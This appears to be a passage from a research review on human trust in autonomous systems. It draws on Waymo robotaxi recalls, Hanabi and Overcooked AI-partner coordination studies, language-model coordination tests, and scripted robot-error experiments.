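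About a week after the order, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A recall of this sort is a formal notice of a defect, which is usually fixed with new software. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns manual traffic control, where a person directs traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, although another report put the number at 3,871.

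CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports an earlier recall for the closed-lane problem, after several incidents in which Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs. The DMV said the company's corrective actions had not stopped its cars from entering construction zones.

Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. Its cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and said the corrected version had been fully in place since 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* cites the regulator's statement that most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. The cars may have driven much further in the year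 after the correction than in the period before, so this doesn't prove the new software was no better, but a complete fix would have left no such incidents.

### What is known about the causes

| Event | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Cruise cars halted at an intersection (2023) | Unknown |
| Cars stopped in fog (2023) | Probably perception |
| Cruise car dragged a pedestrian (2023) | Probably perception |
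| Three Waymos blocked one another (2025) | Unknown, though two had collided |
| Waymos passed stopped school buses (2025–2026) | Unknown |
| Waymos entered closed freeway lanes (2026) | Unknown, perhaps perception and a missing rule |
| Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break (2026) | Unknown, perhaps a missing rule |
| Waymos did not stay stopped for police hand signals (2026) | Unknown, perhaps a missing rule |

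No public evidence shows that a one-sided objective caused any of these events. The traffic break comes closest to looking selfish, since the car tried to get ahead while everyone else waited. But a traffic break makes sense only to someone who knows the convention, and a car that did not recognise it might detect only a slow vehicle ahead and free road beside it. In that case, the car misread the people, the reverse of what happened at the kerb.

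Waymo's description of the closed-lane fault suggests two separate problems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the company as saying that a vehicle "may inadvertently enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane". A car might enter because it failed to recognise the cones or signs, but it would probably continue past barriers and workers only if it also lacked a rule for leaving a closed lane. Waymo said in November that it was still developing a remedy.

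The hand-signal fault may resemble the scene with the family. According to Rivers, the cars failed to *stay* stopped, which suggests that at least some stopped and then set off again. A car that treats an officer as an obstacle would set off as soon as the road looked clear, whereas a human driver would wait for the officer's next signal.

Most of these cases are real errors by the taxi, not perceived irrationality, in which an agent optimises correctly and onlookers misjudge it. If a road worker sees a taxi drive into a closed lane and concludes that something is wrong with it, the worker is right. Making its behaviour more legible would give the worker a little more warning but would not keep the taxi out of the lane.

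### From cautious to assertive

*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes Waymo cars in San Francisco that were once "achingly cautious" but by late 2025 were making illegal U-turns and accelerating hard the moment a light turned green.

In some ways, this should make the cars easier to understand. Drivers behind expect a prompt start at a green light, and it removes one of the unexplained pauses that Brown's group found confusing. It is also close to what Pelikan recommends. But people who think of a Waymo as a machine that obeys the rules won't be looking out for an illegal U-turn.

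Changing how the cars drive could also cause trouble. A company can change a whole fleet's driving with a software update, but the people around the cars learn gradually from experience. In Sagheb and colleagues' experiments, drivers gradually worked out what a simulated car would do and stopped giving way to it. A pedestrian who has learned over several years that a Waymo always waits may step out in front of one that no longer does.

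Bindley's report shows that the cars' driving style changed, but a news report isn't enough to show whether other people now predict them better. Researchers could test this by applying the method of *The Halting Problem* to film of the same junctions before and after the change, counting how often another driver or pedestrian starts to move, stops, and starts again near a Waymo. If assertive cars are easier to predict, these false starts should be less frequent after the change, with no increase in near misses.

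### Good crash figures and an "imminent hazard"

Waymo reports that its cars have been in 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than comparable human-driven vehicles, and in 80% fewer crashes causing any injury. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* repeats these figures but warns that they have many caveats. One is that the company produced them itself, and another is that the result depends on which human drivers and roads count as comparable. Even so, the reported differences are large.

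These figures are consistent with the DMV's judgement, because injury statistics leave out dangerous events in which nobody got hurt. By Waymo's account, those include the entries into closed lanes. A few harmless entries are also poor evidence that entering is safe. If each of the three cars on Highway 101 had independently had a one-in-three chance of hitting somebody, there would still have been about a 30% chance that none of them did. The DMV had to consider what would happen if the cars kept entering closed lanes.

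Injury statistics don't include blocked streets, confused families or drivers stuck at junctions. Driverless taxis could reduce injuries in a city while causing more annoyance, and residents notice the annoyance far more often than they notice an avoided crash. Brown reports plenty of resistance among San Francisco's residents and links it to the traffic jams the cars caused.

Public trust in driverless cars therefore depends on who is asked and what they are asked. Asking people whether they would ride in one measures their trust as passengers, who choose the car and can go back to taking the bus. Tatum, the family at the kerb and the workers on Highway 101 had no such choice. To learn how the cars' behaviour affects people like them, researchers would have to ask people whether they would cross in front of a driverless taxi that had stopped, and whether they had ever done so.

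## A card-game partner trained with copies of itself

Players of the cooperative card game Hanabi know the objective from the rules, whereas outsiders have to guess what a driverless taxi is optimising. All the players share one score, so a computer partner has nothing to gain at a person's expense. People can still distrust it, even when the team does well.

In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a pile of each colour in ascending order, for up to 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The third card played out of order ends the game. There are too few hints to describe every card, so players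 read more into a hint than its literal meaning. Pointing out a single red card, for instance, can mean "play this one".

### Codes that only copies understand

Developers often train game-playing programs by self-play, where a program plays a huge number of games with copies of itself and learns whatever raises the score. The copies pick up the same habits, including arbitrary ones. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

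A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, because 1 is more than 0.9 and copies always match. A second program, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one. The two programs match one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. If both had picked the 0.9-point lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time. The nine levers are tied, but each program broke the tie during training, so neither wavers as the car between two lanes did. A commitment rule would only hold them to their incompatible choices.

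Hints can work in the same way. Suppose two copies learn to use the five colours as a code for the five positions in a hand, so that "red" means "play your first card", "blue" means "play your second", and so on. There are 120 such codes, all equally good. Two programs with randomly chosen codes would share the whole code one time in 120 and would misread any particular hint four times out of five. (Real codes are messier, because a player can name only colours that the partner holds.)

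Hu and colleagues found such codes in programs trained by self-play. One program named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and a separately trained program took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

### Shuffling the colours

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, makes such codes useless during training. In every game, each copy sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so when one copy names red, the other may see blue. A code that depends on particular colours then usually fails, and the program doesn't learn it. In the lever game, relabelling the nine equal levers gives a program only a one-in-nine chance of matching its partner on any of them, so it learns to pick the odd one.

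The method can shuffle only things that are interchangeable. Numbers are not, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. Meanings attached to numbers therefore survive. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that programs trained this way tend to name a card's number to mean "play it". A code can also survive if it treats all colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' programs used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

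The researchers trained twelve programs with each of four methods and paired them up. Two of the methods also trained the programs to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with separately trained programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
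| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with a copy are almost identical, so they give no warning of the failures in the last column.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with the best Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. People averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play, and Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties (p = .004). The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point, so scoring well with near-copies did not mean it would score well with people. The researchers measured scores but did not ask the players what they thought of their partners.

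### The same score but less trust

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine adults, most of whom considered themselves experienced players, had a practice game and then played three games with each partner. The researchers balanced the order of the partners and did not tell participants which one they were playing with. They expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it.

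The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), so there is no sign that Other-Play lowered them. But the sample was small and the decks varied, so this doesn't prove that the two partners were equally good.

When participants compared the partners directly at the end, they preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also rated it as more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. All seven differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no clear difference in mental workload, and comments suggested that Other-Play sometimes seemed less demanding because people had given up on working with it. One participant said of Other-Play, which kept failing to act on their hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

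Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 out of a possible 75 over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news article about the study, says that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned partner. The ratings after each game were more mixed. Experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, but novices rated the two partners about the same. Responses to the statement "I do not trust the agent" showed no significant effect of partner or experience, so the evidence on trust comes from participants' final direct comparison of the two partners.

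Participants correctly understood that the partner had the same goal as they did. But Other-Play had been trained to maximise its score with a partner trained in the same way, while a person naturally expects a partner to try to score well with *them*. Siu and colleagues point out that human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, which Other-Play does not allow for.

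### What people read into a hint

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure how much information players get from hints beyond their literal content. For every card a person plays, they calculate the probability that it will fail, using only what the hints literally said and the cards in view. If the card could be any of eight equally likely cards and three would be playable, the probability of failure is 5/8. They then subtract the actual failure rate from the predicted one. If the cards fail much less often than predicted, the choice of hint must have carried extra information.

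In games between two people, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. The researchers also analysed older games in which 228 people had played with one or more of three rule-based programs. Two of these programs chose each hint to prompt a particular move. The third, called Outer, gave informative hints without accounting for how a person might act on them.

If the hints are taken literally, people took about the same risks with all three programs, playing cards with an average failure probability of 38% to 41%. With Outer, 34.4% of the cards actually failed, compared with 14.4% with the most successful of the other two. People seem to have assumed that each hint had a purpose, whichever program gave it. Outer's hints were true, but a person who took one as an instruction could still lose a life. Two enthusiasts made over half of the plays, but the difference between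 Outer and the other programs also held when the researchers compared the same person's games with different partners.

Experienced players also use signals that a trained partner may never have encountered. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares human games with those of programs trained by off-belief learning. In this method, the first program learns to take past moves only at face value. Each later program learns to interpret moves as if the previous one had made them, so conventions build up from a shared literal reading.

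The fifth program in the series averaged 24.16 points with itself, while the human games averaged 18.52. But people used a kind of hint that none of the programs learned, in which pointing out one card tells the partner to play a different one. About 4% of human plays followed such a hint, and these plays failed far less often than a literal reading of the hint predicted. The players belonged to an online community that teaches a system of conventions, so a beginner would probably miss the signal too. But an expert who gave this hint to one of the programs and didn't see it play the intended card could easily conclude that it wasn't paying attention.

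### Moves that look like mistakes

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger follow-up in which 241 people each played four games with each of two partners from a pool of eight. Programs trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, which combined six questions, including one about trust. A learned partner can therefore please people at least as well as a rule-based one.

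SmartBot and Other-Play got similar ratings this time. Siu and colleagues say that this largely supports their earlier result, but the similar ratings don't match the strong preference for SmartBot in 2021 well. A possible explanation is that the new participants included fewer experts, since novices had rated the two alike in the first study.

The team's score only weakly predicted how people rated a partner. The correlation was 0.20, excluding a program that moved at random, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

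Participants could also press a button when their partner's last move seemed "questionable". In 43% of the presses after a played card, the program had enough information to know that the card would not fit, so people were right to object. In only 13% of the presses after a discard, the program could have known that the card was playable. The other presses may have followed good moves that people misunderstood or subtler mistakes, but the button data can't distinguish between them.

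Siu and colleagues estimate that if a partner discarded a known playable card in one more move out of every hundred, its teamwork rating would fall by about a quarter of the scale. This estimate goes well beyond their data, because no partner in the AI-only games except the random program did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves.

They compare misunderstood good moves with move 37 in the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake but turned out to be pivotal. AlphaGo did not need Lee to understand the move, but a brilliant hint in Hanabi is useless if the partner takes it for a blunder. The value of a move in Hanabi therefore depends partly on how the partner interprets it.

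### Cooks that expect a copy

The video game Overcooked poses similar problems without hidden cards. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for cooking and serving three-onion soups. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues paired each of 60 people with one of three AI partners. One had trained by self-play, another with a varied population of programs, and the third with a model of human play that the researchers built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

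People scored significantly more with the third partner than with the self-play one (p = .01) or the population-trained one (p < .01). In some kitchens, they scored more with it than pairs of people did together. The human model was crude, so a model of people apparently doesn't need to be very accurate to help a program work with them.

The self-play partner made mistakes because it acted as if it were playing with a copy of itself. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would go round in a particular direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. In another kitchen, it used only one of the two pots, and waited for the person to empty that pot while the person filled the other.

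Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play works much better in competitive games than in cooperative ones. An opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier, but a plan that relies on a perfect partner can fail badly when the partner does something else. In their example, the program chooses a branch that should earn 8 points and gets 1.

Newer partners do better, but studies have measured trust less often than score. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested a program that adapts to its partner's strategy, with data from 119 people. They scored significantly more with it than with either of two other learned partners, but their trust in it was significantly higher than in only one of the two. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people averaged 476 points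 with a program that predicts its partner's intentions, compared with 356 and 370 with two earlier programs, and 48 of them ranked it first.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports fewer physical conflicts between its program and 40 human players, though scores with people were still generally lower than scores between programs. So learned partners score clearly higher than before, and people prefer some of the newer ones. It is unknown whether people now trust them as much as a human partner, because the trust comparison and the ranking involved only computer partners.

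### Language models as partners

A language model has read a great deal of human writing, including descriptions of games, so one might expect it to share people's conventions. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested this in Hanabi with stand-ins for human players, which are programs trained on more than 100,000 human games. These are the average scores when a stand-in played with each partner:

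| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Another human stand-in | 22.76 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |

DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model with no special training in Hanabi, scored zero in at least half of its games because the team made three mistakes. A written description of the conventions nearly doubled its average score, but the score was still well below that of off-belief learning, which used no human games. The model did relatively better with three players, averaging more than 14 points.

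*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with one another in a much simpler game. The first player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is by switching a light on or off. The second player sees only the light and guesses the animal. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and show the animal, which guarantees the team a total of 5.

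If the players have no agreed code, a guess based on the light is right half the time and earns nothing on average. Signalling beats removing the wall only if the players have more than a 75% chance of reading the light the same way. But most of the leading models used the light. Gemini 3 Pro switched it on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 read "on" as a dog. In its reasoning, each model wrote that its own code was the usual or natural one, though Gemini also wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer it. These models had not trained together on the game, yet they behaved as if their partner were a copy of themselves.

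More capable models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, both fairly small, usually removed the wall, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning did make Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often.

Hayler and colleagues got the models to remove the wall consistently by instructing them to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. The instruction was a drawback in games where partners could develop a convention as they played, because the models kept taking the safe option instead. All these tests paired models with models. With a person, such caution would prevent some misunderstandings, but it could also make a model ignore a signal the person has been patiently trying to establish, much as the Hanabi player's partner ignored hints.

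## Robots made to err or act unpredictably in trust experiments

A Hanabi player who distrusts a computer partner may be reacting to its strange hints, to the points the team loses, or to both. Experimenters can separate such causes by scripting a robot's behaviour, changing one part of the script and comparing how people respond. This gives better evidence of cause and effect than video of taxis in traffic. But the script usually has the robot make an error, such as fetching the wrong object or failing to answer, so people who conclude that it has gone wrong are right. Only a few experiments come close to scripting a robot that correctly pursues an objective people don't expect.

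### What mistakes do to trust ratings

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), 40 people visited a home with a companion robot. While showing what it could do, the robot worked correctly for one group but navigated badly and gave faulty replies for the other. It then made unusual requests, such as asking the visitor to water a plant with orange juice. People who had met the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and less trustworthy.

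Later experiments found smaller effects. *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust* reports two laboratory studies by Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, with 160 people in total. In one, a humanoid robot called Pepper told participants how to assemble a toy car and made either a technical error or a decision error. The other used a different robot and measured trust by how people positioned themselves around it. Errors lowered trust only weakly. Flook and colleagues had expected technical errors to reduce trust less, because people would see them as easier to fix, but they found no significant difference between types of error in either study.

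In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) deliberately programmed faults into a robot's routine. According to Flook and colleagues, people liked the faulty robot more, and the faults did not significantly change how much they trusted it.

These weak effects seem to conflict with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, by Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011). Kannan, Yu and colleagues point out in *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* that it found performance influenced trust in robots more than anything else did. Both results can be true, since the largest of several influences may still be small in a single short meeting. The meta-analysis also doesn't show what happens to trust when a robot performs well but its behavior looks odd. Robots that perform badly usually behave strangely as well, so a link between performance and trust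 doesn't show whether people are reacting to the performance or the strangeness. The Hanabi study that found lower trust at similar scores is more informative on this point.

Kannan and colleagues ran a small version of Salem's experiment, in which a robot fetched three household objects. People gave the highest ratings to a robot that got the first two wrong and the third right, although the groups were tiny and the differences in trust were not significant (p = .101). One participant commented that the robot would be useful after more training, so this may be because people saw the two mistakes as an early stage in learning. They would have been less likely to see them that way if the robot had got the first object right and the other two wrong.

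### Odd behaviour with no purpose

Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, come closer to testing strangeness by itself. Twenty-seven young adults played a quiz with Pepper, which is 1.2 metres tall and has a friendly, rounded body. The robot behaved differently in each round of four questions, and participants rated it after every round. Higher numbers are better in every column:

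| What the robot did | Comfort (1–7) | Felt safety (1–5) | Sense of control (1–8) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played normally | 5.02 | 3.70 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Did odd things between questions | 4.55 | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Belittled the person's answers | 3.99 | 3.34 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Came close and kept demanding answers | 3.56 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Failed to understand speech | 3.41 | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

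In the odd round, the robot said that it had an error and could not move, then went to sleep for 30 seconds. It woke up, approached the participant with an alarm sounding, stopped about 0.6 metres away, and opened and closed its hands twice. Then it asked the next question as if nothing had happened. Later in the round, it rotated its head for no reason.

Akalin and colleagues found that trust fell significantly, from 85.6 to 74.0, when the robot behaved unpredictably. Comfort, felt safety and sense of control were not significantly lower than in the normal round, but comfort fell by about half a point, and 27 people may have been too few to establish a difference of that size. Because trust fell, the researchers go too far in concluding that brief unpredictable behaviour left the ratings unaffected as long as the robot could still do its job.

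The fall in trust is hard to interpret because the questionnaire counts predictability as part of trust. Its 14 items ask what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, be predictable, act consistently, have errors or malfunction. If people changed only their answers to those four items, by about 40 points each, the average would fall by as much as it did. They could have been accurately describing what they had just seen while remaining as willing as before to depend on the robot. Any study that uses such a scale will find some connection between predictability and trust.

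In the round in which the robot demanded answers, it showed a sum on its screen, came as close to people as in the odd round, and repeated phrases like "Give me your answer" every second and a half. Its aim was clear, yet people felt significantly less safe than in the odd round (p < .05) and much less in control. The stress of mental arithmetic may explain some of this, but the result is still evidence that a robot with an obvious aim can be more unsettling than one with no apparent aim.

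The robot's failure to understand speech damaged trust the most, probably because it was the only behaviour that stopped the robot from running the quiz properly. Many people could not tell whether the robot or their own English pronunciation was at fault. Some pressed a button on the wristband that was recording their pulse, hoping it would control the robot, and one person did this seven times.

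Half of the participants saw the odd and failing behaviour early in the session and half saw it late, but the timing made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that a run of errors affects trust, particularly near the end of an interaction. With about 13 people in each half, Akalin's experiment could easily have missed an effect of timing.

Akalin and colleagues distinguish the behaviour they tested from that of a robot acting for a purpose people can't see. Their example is a robot that confuses its user by taking a longer path to avoid a collision. Pepper's hand movements had no purpose. Participants who took them for a malfunction had understood the script, but an observer who thinks the drain-inspecting robot in the courtyard is malfunctioning is mistaken. Pepper's movements also didn't get in anyone's way. In the tea-making experiment,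 where the arm's erratic path made a shared job harder, people did give it lower ratings for safety and comfort.

### An arm that would not give way

A robot can be easy to predict and still lose trust by ignoring the person beside it. Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues, in *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion*, had 25 people assemble cardboard sandwiches while an arm moved three empty seasoning bottles over the same table. Several times a second, the arm's program checked whether the two could collide before the arm was able to stop. When a collision was possible, the arm did one of four things:

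| Arm's response | Trust (1–5) | Predictability (1–5) | Arm's time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept going | 2.63 | 3.21 | 80 s |
| Backed off for a second, then kept going | 3.01 | 3.23 | 85 s |
| Stopped until the way was clear | 3.31 | 3.25 | 120 s |
| Backed off, then stopped until the way was clear | 3.31 | 3.17 | 125 s |

The arm that backed off and waited got significantly higher trust ratings than the one that kept going (p = .025). No other pair differed significantly. The retreat itself probably did not cause the difference, since the arm that simply stopped got the same average rating.

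The arm that kept going followed a fixed path, but it behaved as it would have if its objective had counted only its own task. Its behavior wasn't confused, and people found it no harder to predict than the others, but they trusted it less. This fits the distinction between a car that seems inconsiderate and one that seems senseless. It also suggests that making a selfish robot clearer would not by itself win back the trust it loses by being selfish.

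The arm took 45 seconds (56%) longer when it backed off and waited than when it kept going, and people finished their sandwiches no sooner. Opinions about giving way were divided. One participant said the arm was obstructing them when it stopped, and another liked it best when it ignored them completely, because they could then predict what would happen next. Each person tried each version only once, so the averages may reflect first impressions more than what it would be like to work beside the arm all day.

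### Knowing what comes next

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find a robot more predictable without trusting it more. The study used videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In each clip, Spot was about to turn, set off, pass someone or meet a pedestrian at a crossing. It either gave no signal or signalled its next action through its body, lights, speech or a text display. Some clips combined signals that agreed or conflicted. The 210 participants each watched ten clips and predicted what Spot would do next, choosing from five actions and "other".

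| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than guessing. Body movements, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, roughly tripled their accuracy. Text also worked, which is unsurprising because a display that reads "TURNING LEFT" gives people the answer.

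After each clip, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people, and the ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. The average was about 4.5 with no signal and just over 5 with text or speech. Body movement did not raise trust at all, and it made people significantly less confident in their predictions than they were with no signal (about 4.2 against 4.7), although they were right three times as often.

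Clear signals may still affect trust. Participants saw only about one clip of each kind, so the ratings were noisy, and the average ratings for text and speech were slightly higher. But a small effect wouldn't be surprising because, as with the reaching arm, a person who knows where a robot will go still knows little about whether it would hit her. Viewers at home also didn't need to get out of the robot's way, so they didn't get the practical benefit that people in the tea experiment did.

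Pagliarani and colleagues argue that people should be able to understand a robot mainly from its movement, with other signals to clear up what remains ambiguous. They note that a hesitation can mean caution, yielding, replanning or failure. By Cohen and colleagues' figures, people who had only the movement to go by were wrong more than half the time. However, Cohen and colleagues had not optimised the body movements, and they point out that text and speech depend on language, a quiet street and a clear view of the display. A pedestrian who can't read the display may have to rely on the robot's movement.

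### Following a robot that has just gone wrong

People's opinions of a robot after it errs don't always predict how they act toward it. In Salem's experiment, the robot's faults lowered ratings of its trustworthiness but did not seem to have much influence on whether people complied with its requests. When the robot asked them to pour orange juice on a plant, 27 of the 40 participants did. It also asked them to throw away someone's letters and to use a password to get confidential information from a laptop.

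A study of forty people is too small to rule out a moderate effect on compliance. If the two groups were the same size, the difference in compliance with the orange-juice request would have been significant only if at least 17 of the 20 people with the correct robot had agreed and at most 10 of the 20 with the faulty one. Salem and colleagues did find that compliance depended on the type of request, in particular on whether its effects could be undone.

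Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested how much people relied on a robot when more seemed to be at stake. *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) quotes an account of the set-up. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a brightly coloured robot to a conference room, where they would fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some participants, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the participants were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with smoke and set off an alarm.

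The robot was waiting outside with a lit sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot". In the main part of the experiment, all 26 people followed it, even though they knew of a simpler way out and it had just led some of them by an obviously roundabout route. Several said the sign made the robot seem official. Flook and colleagues describe people who had seen faults on the tour as an exception, which is hard to reconcile with all 26 having followed the robot.

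The circling robot resembles an agent with an unexpected objective more closely than Salem's faulty robot does. Nobody told participants why it had circled, so they could have thought it was checking the rooms. They still followed it when the alarm went off.

Even someone who reasons well can lose trust in a robot and still rely on it in this way. Suppose a visitor thinks she has a 50% chance of choosing the best way out by herself. Before the tour she would have put the robot's chance at 90%, and after watching it circle she puts it at 60%. On a questionnaire, her trust would have fallen by a third, but she should still follow the robot. Her rating can fall gradually, but she should stop following only when the robot's chance drops below that of her best alternative. She should need more confidence in the robot before following a request that can't be undone, because a mistake would do more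 harm.

That doesn't justify every participant's decision to follow the robot in the smoke. People who already knew a direct route had a good alternative, and the sign was weak evidence that the robot knew a better one. Participants may also have assumed that researchers would not let them come to harm, in which case they were relying on the university and not on the robot. Flook and colleagues similarly worry that participants answering questionnaires may be rating the researcher who programmed the robot. Some of Akalin's participants said they felt comfortable because the experimenter could step in.

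In a later experiment, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had a robot guide people out of a simulated maze under time pressure. According to Flook and colleagues, people did comply less after the robot had been too slow or had failed entirely. These failures were probably harder to excuse because participants had already watched the robot fail at the same task.

### Doing the wrong thing well

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used a measure between a rating and an act of reliance. They told 326 people online that a robot arm would try to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their payment on the arm or on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence as positive for a bet on the arm and negative for a bet on the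 coin, so scores ran from −5 to 5. Someone who wants to keep the money should bet on the arm only if she thinks it will succeed more than half the time.

Each person first saw one of eleven videos. This is how the score changed after six of them:

| What the arm did | Average change |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle about because its gripper did not open | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze | −2.46 |
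| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.31 |

The arm with the marker, the stapler or the flask moved fluently but completed a different task from the one it had been given. Of all the scripted behaviours in these experiments, this is the closest to an agent that correctly optimises an unexpected objective, and it reduced trust less than fumbling or freezing did. One participant who had seen the arm put the stapler in the bin believed in the arm's abilities but was less sure that it would pick up the right item.

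The evidence for this ranking is weak. The overall test for a difference between the five failures gave p = .034, which rose to .068 after correction for multiple tests. The flask result should also count for less, because 42% of the people who saw that video thought the arm had succeeded. Without the flask, the arm lost 1.8 fewer points on average in the two remaining wrong-task videos than in the two physical failures. That gap is about twice its standard error, and the comparison was chosen after the results were known. The loss for the marker video, in which both the object and the destination were wrong, can't be reliably distinguished from the loss for the fumble.

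Anyone could see what the arm was doing with the stapler, so its skill was obvious even though its goal was wrong. But people who watch a robot zigzag across the courtyard to inspect drains they don't know about see neither a goal nor any skill in reaching it. To them its path would look more like the fumble. If so, an unexpected objective should reduce trust in a robot much more when people can't work out what the objective is, but Violette and colleagues did not test a hidden objective.

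Trust in the arm recovered quickly. After everyone had watched two more videos, both successful, 95% of participants bet on the arm with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had shown only a failure still scored it a little lower than the rest (3.88 against 4.58, p < .001). A first video that showed a failure followed by a success had an effect on the score indistinguishable from that of a success alone. This is encouraging for a robot that errs once, but a robot with the wrong objective will repeat its error and put the stapler in the bin again.

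Violette and colleagues call their measure perceived reliability and cite a second meta-analysis, by Hancock and colleagues (2023), to connect it with trustworthiness. Perceived reliability is narrower than trust, since a person could bet on a robot arm to move a bottle and still not want to put her hand near it.

### When people see a mind in the machine

Some of the people who watched the arm put the marker in the mug thought it was disobeying, when it had simply failed to do the task. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz and colleagues (2010) found this tendency with much simpler machines. People credited gadgets with more of a mind when the gadgets behaved unpredictably, and the researchers argue that this helps people explain and anticipate what the gadgets do.

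Errors can have the same effect in robots. In a 2013 experiment that both Flook and Kannan describe, Salem, Eyssel and colleagues had a humanoid robot give instructions with gestures that were sometimes wrong. Participants found this robot more humanlike and likeable than one whose gestures were right, but they did worse at the task.

People who see a mind in a robot don't necessarily trust it, because they may think it has aims of its own, as some suspected of the erratic arm in the tea experiment. Suppose a person thinks a robot is 60% likely to be capable of a job and, if capable, 95% likely to do it as asked. She should expect it to do the job 57% of the time. Then the robot does something that looks clever and wilful, and she sees more of a mind in it. She now thinks it is 90% likely to be capable but, if capable, only 40% likely to do as asked, so her expectation falls to 36%.

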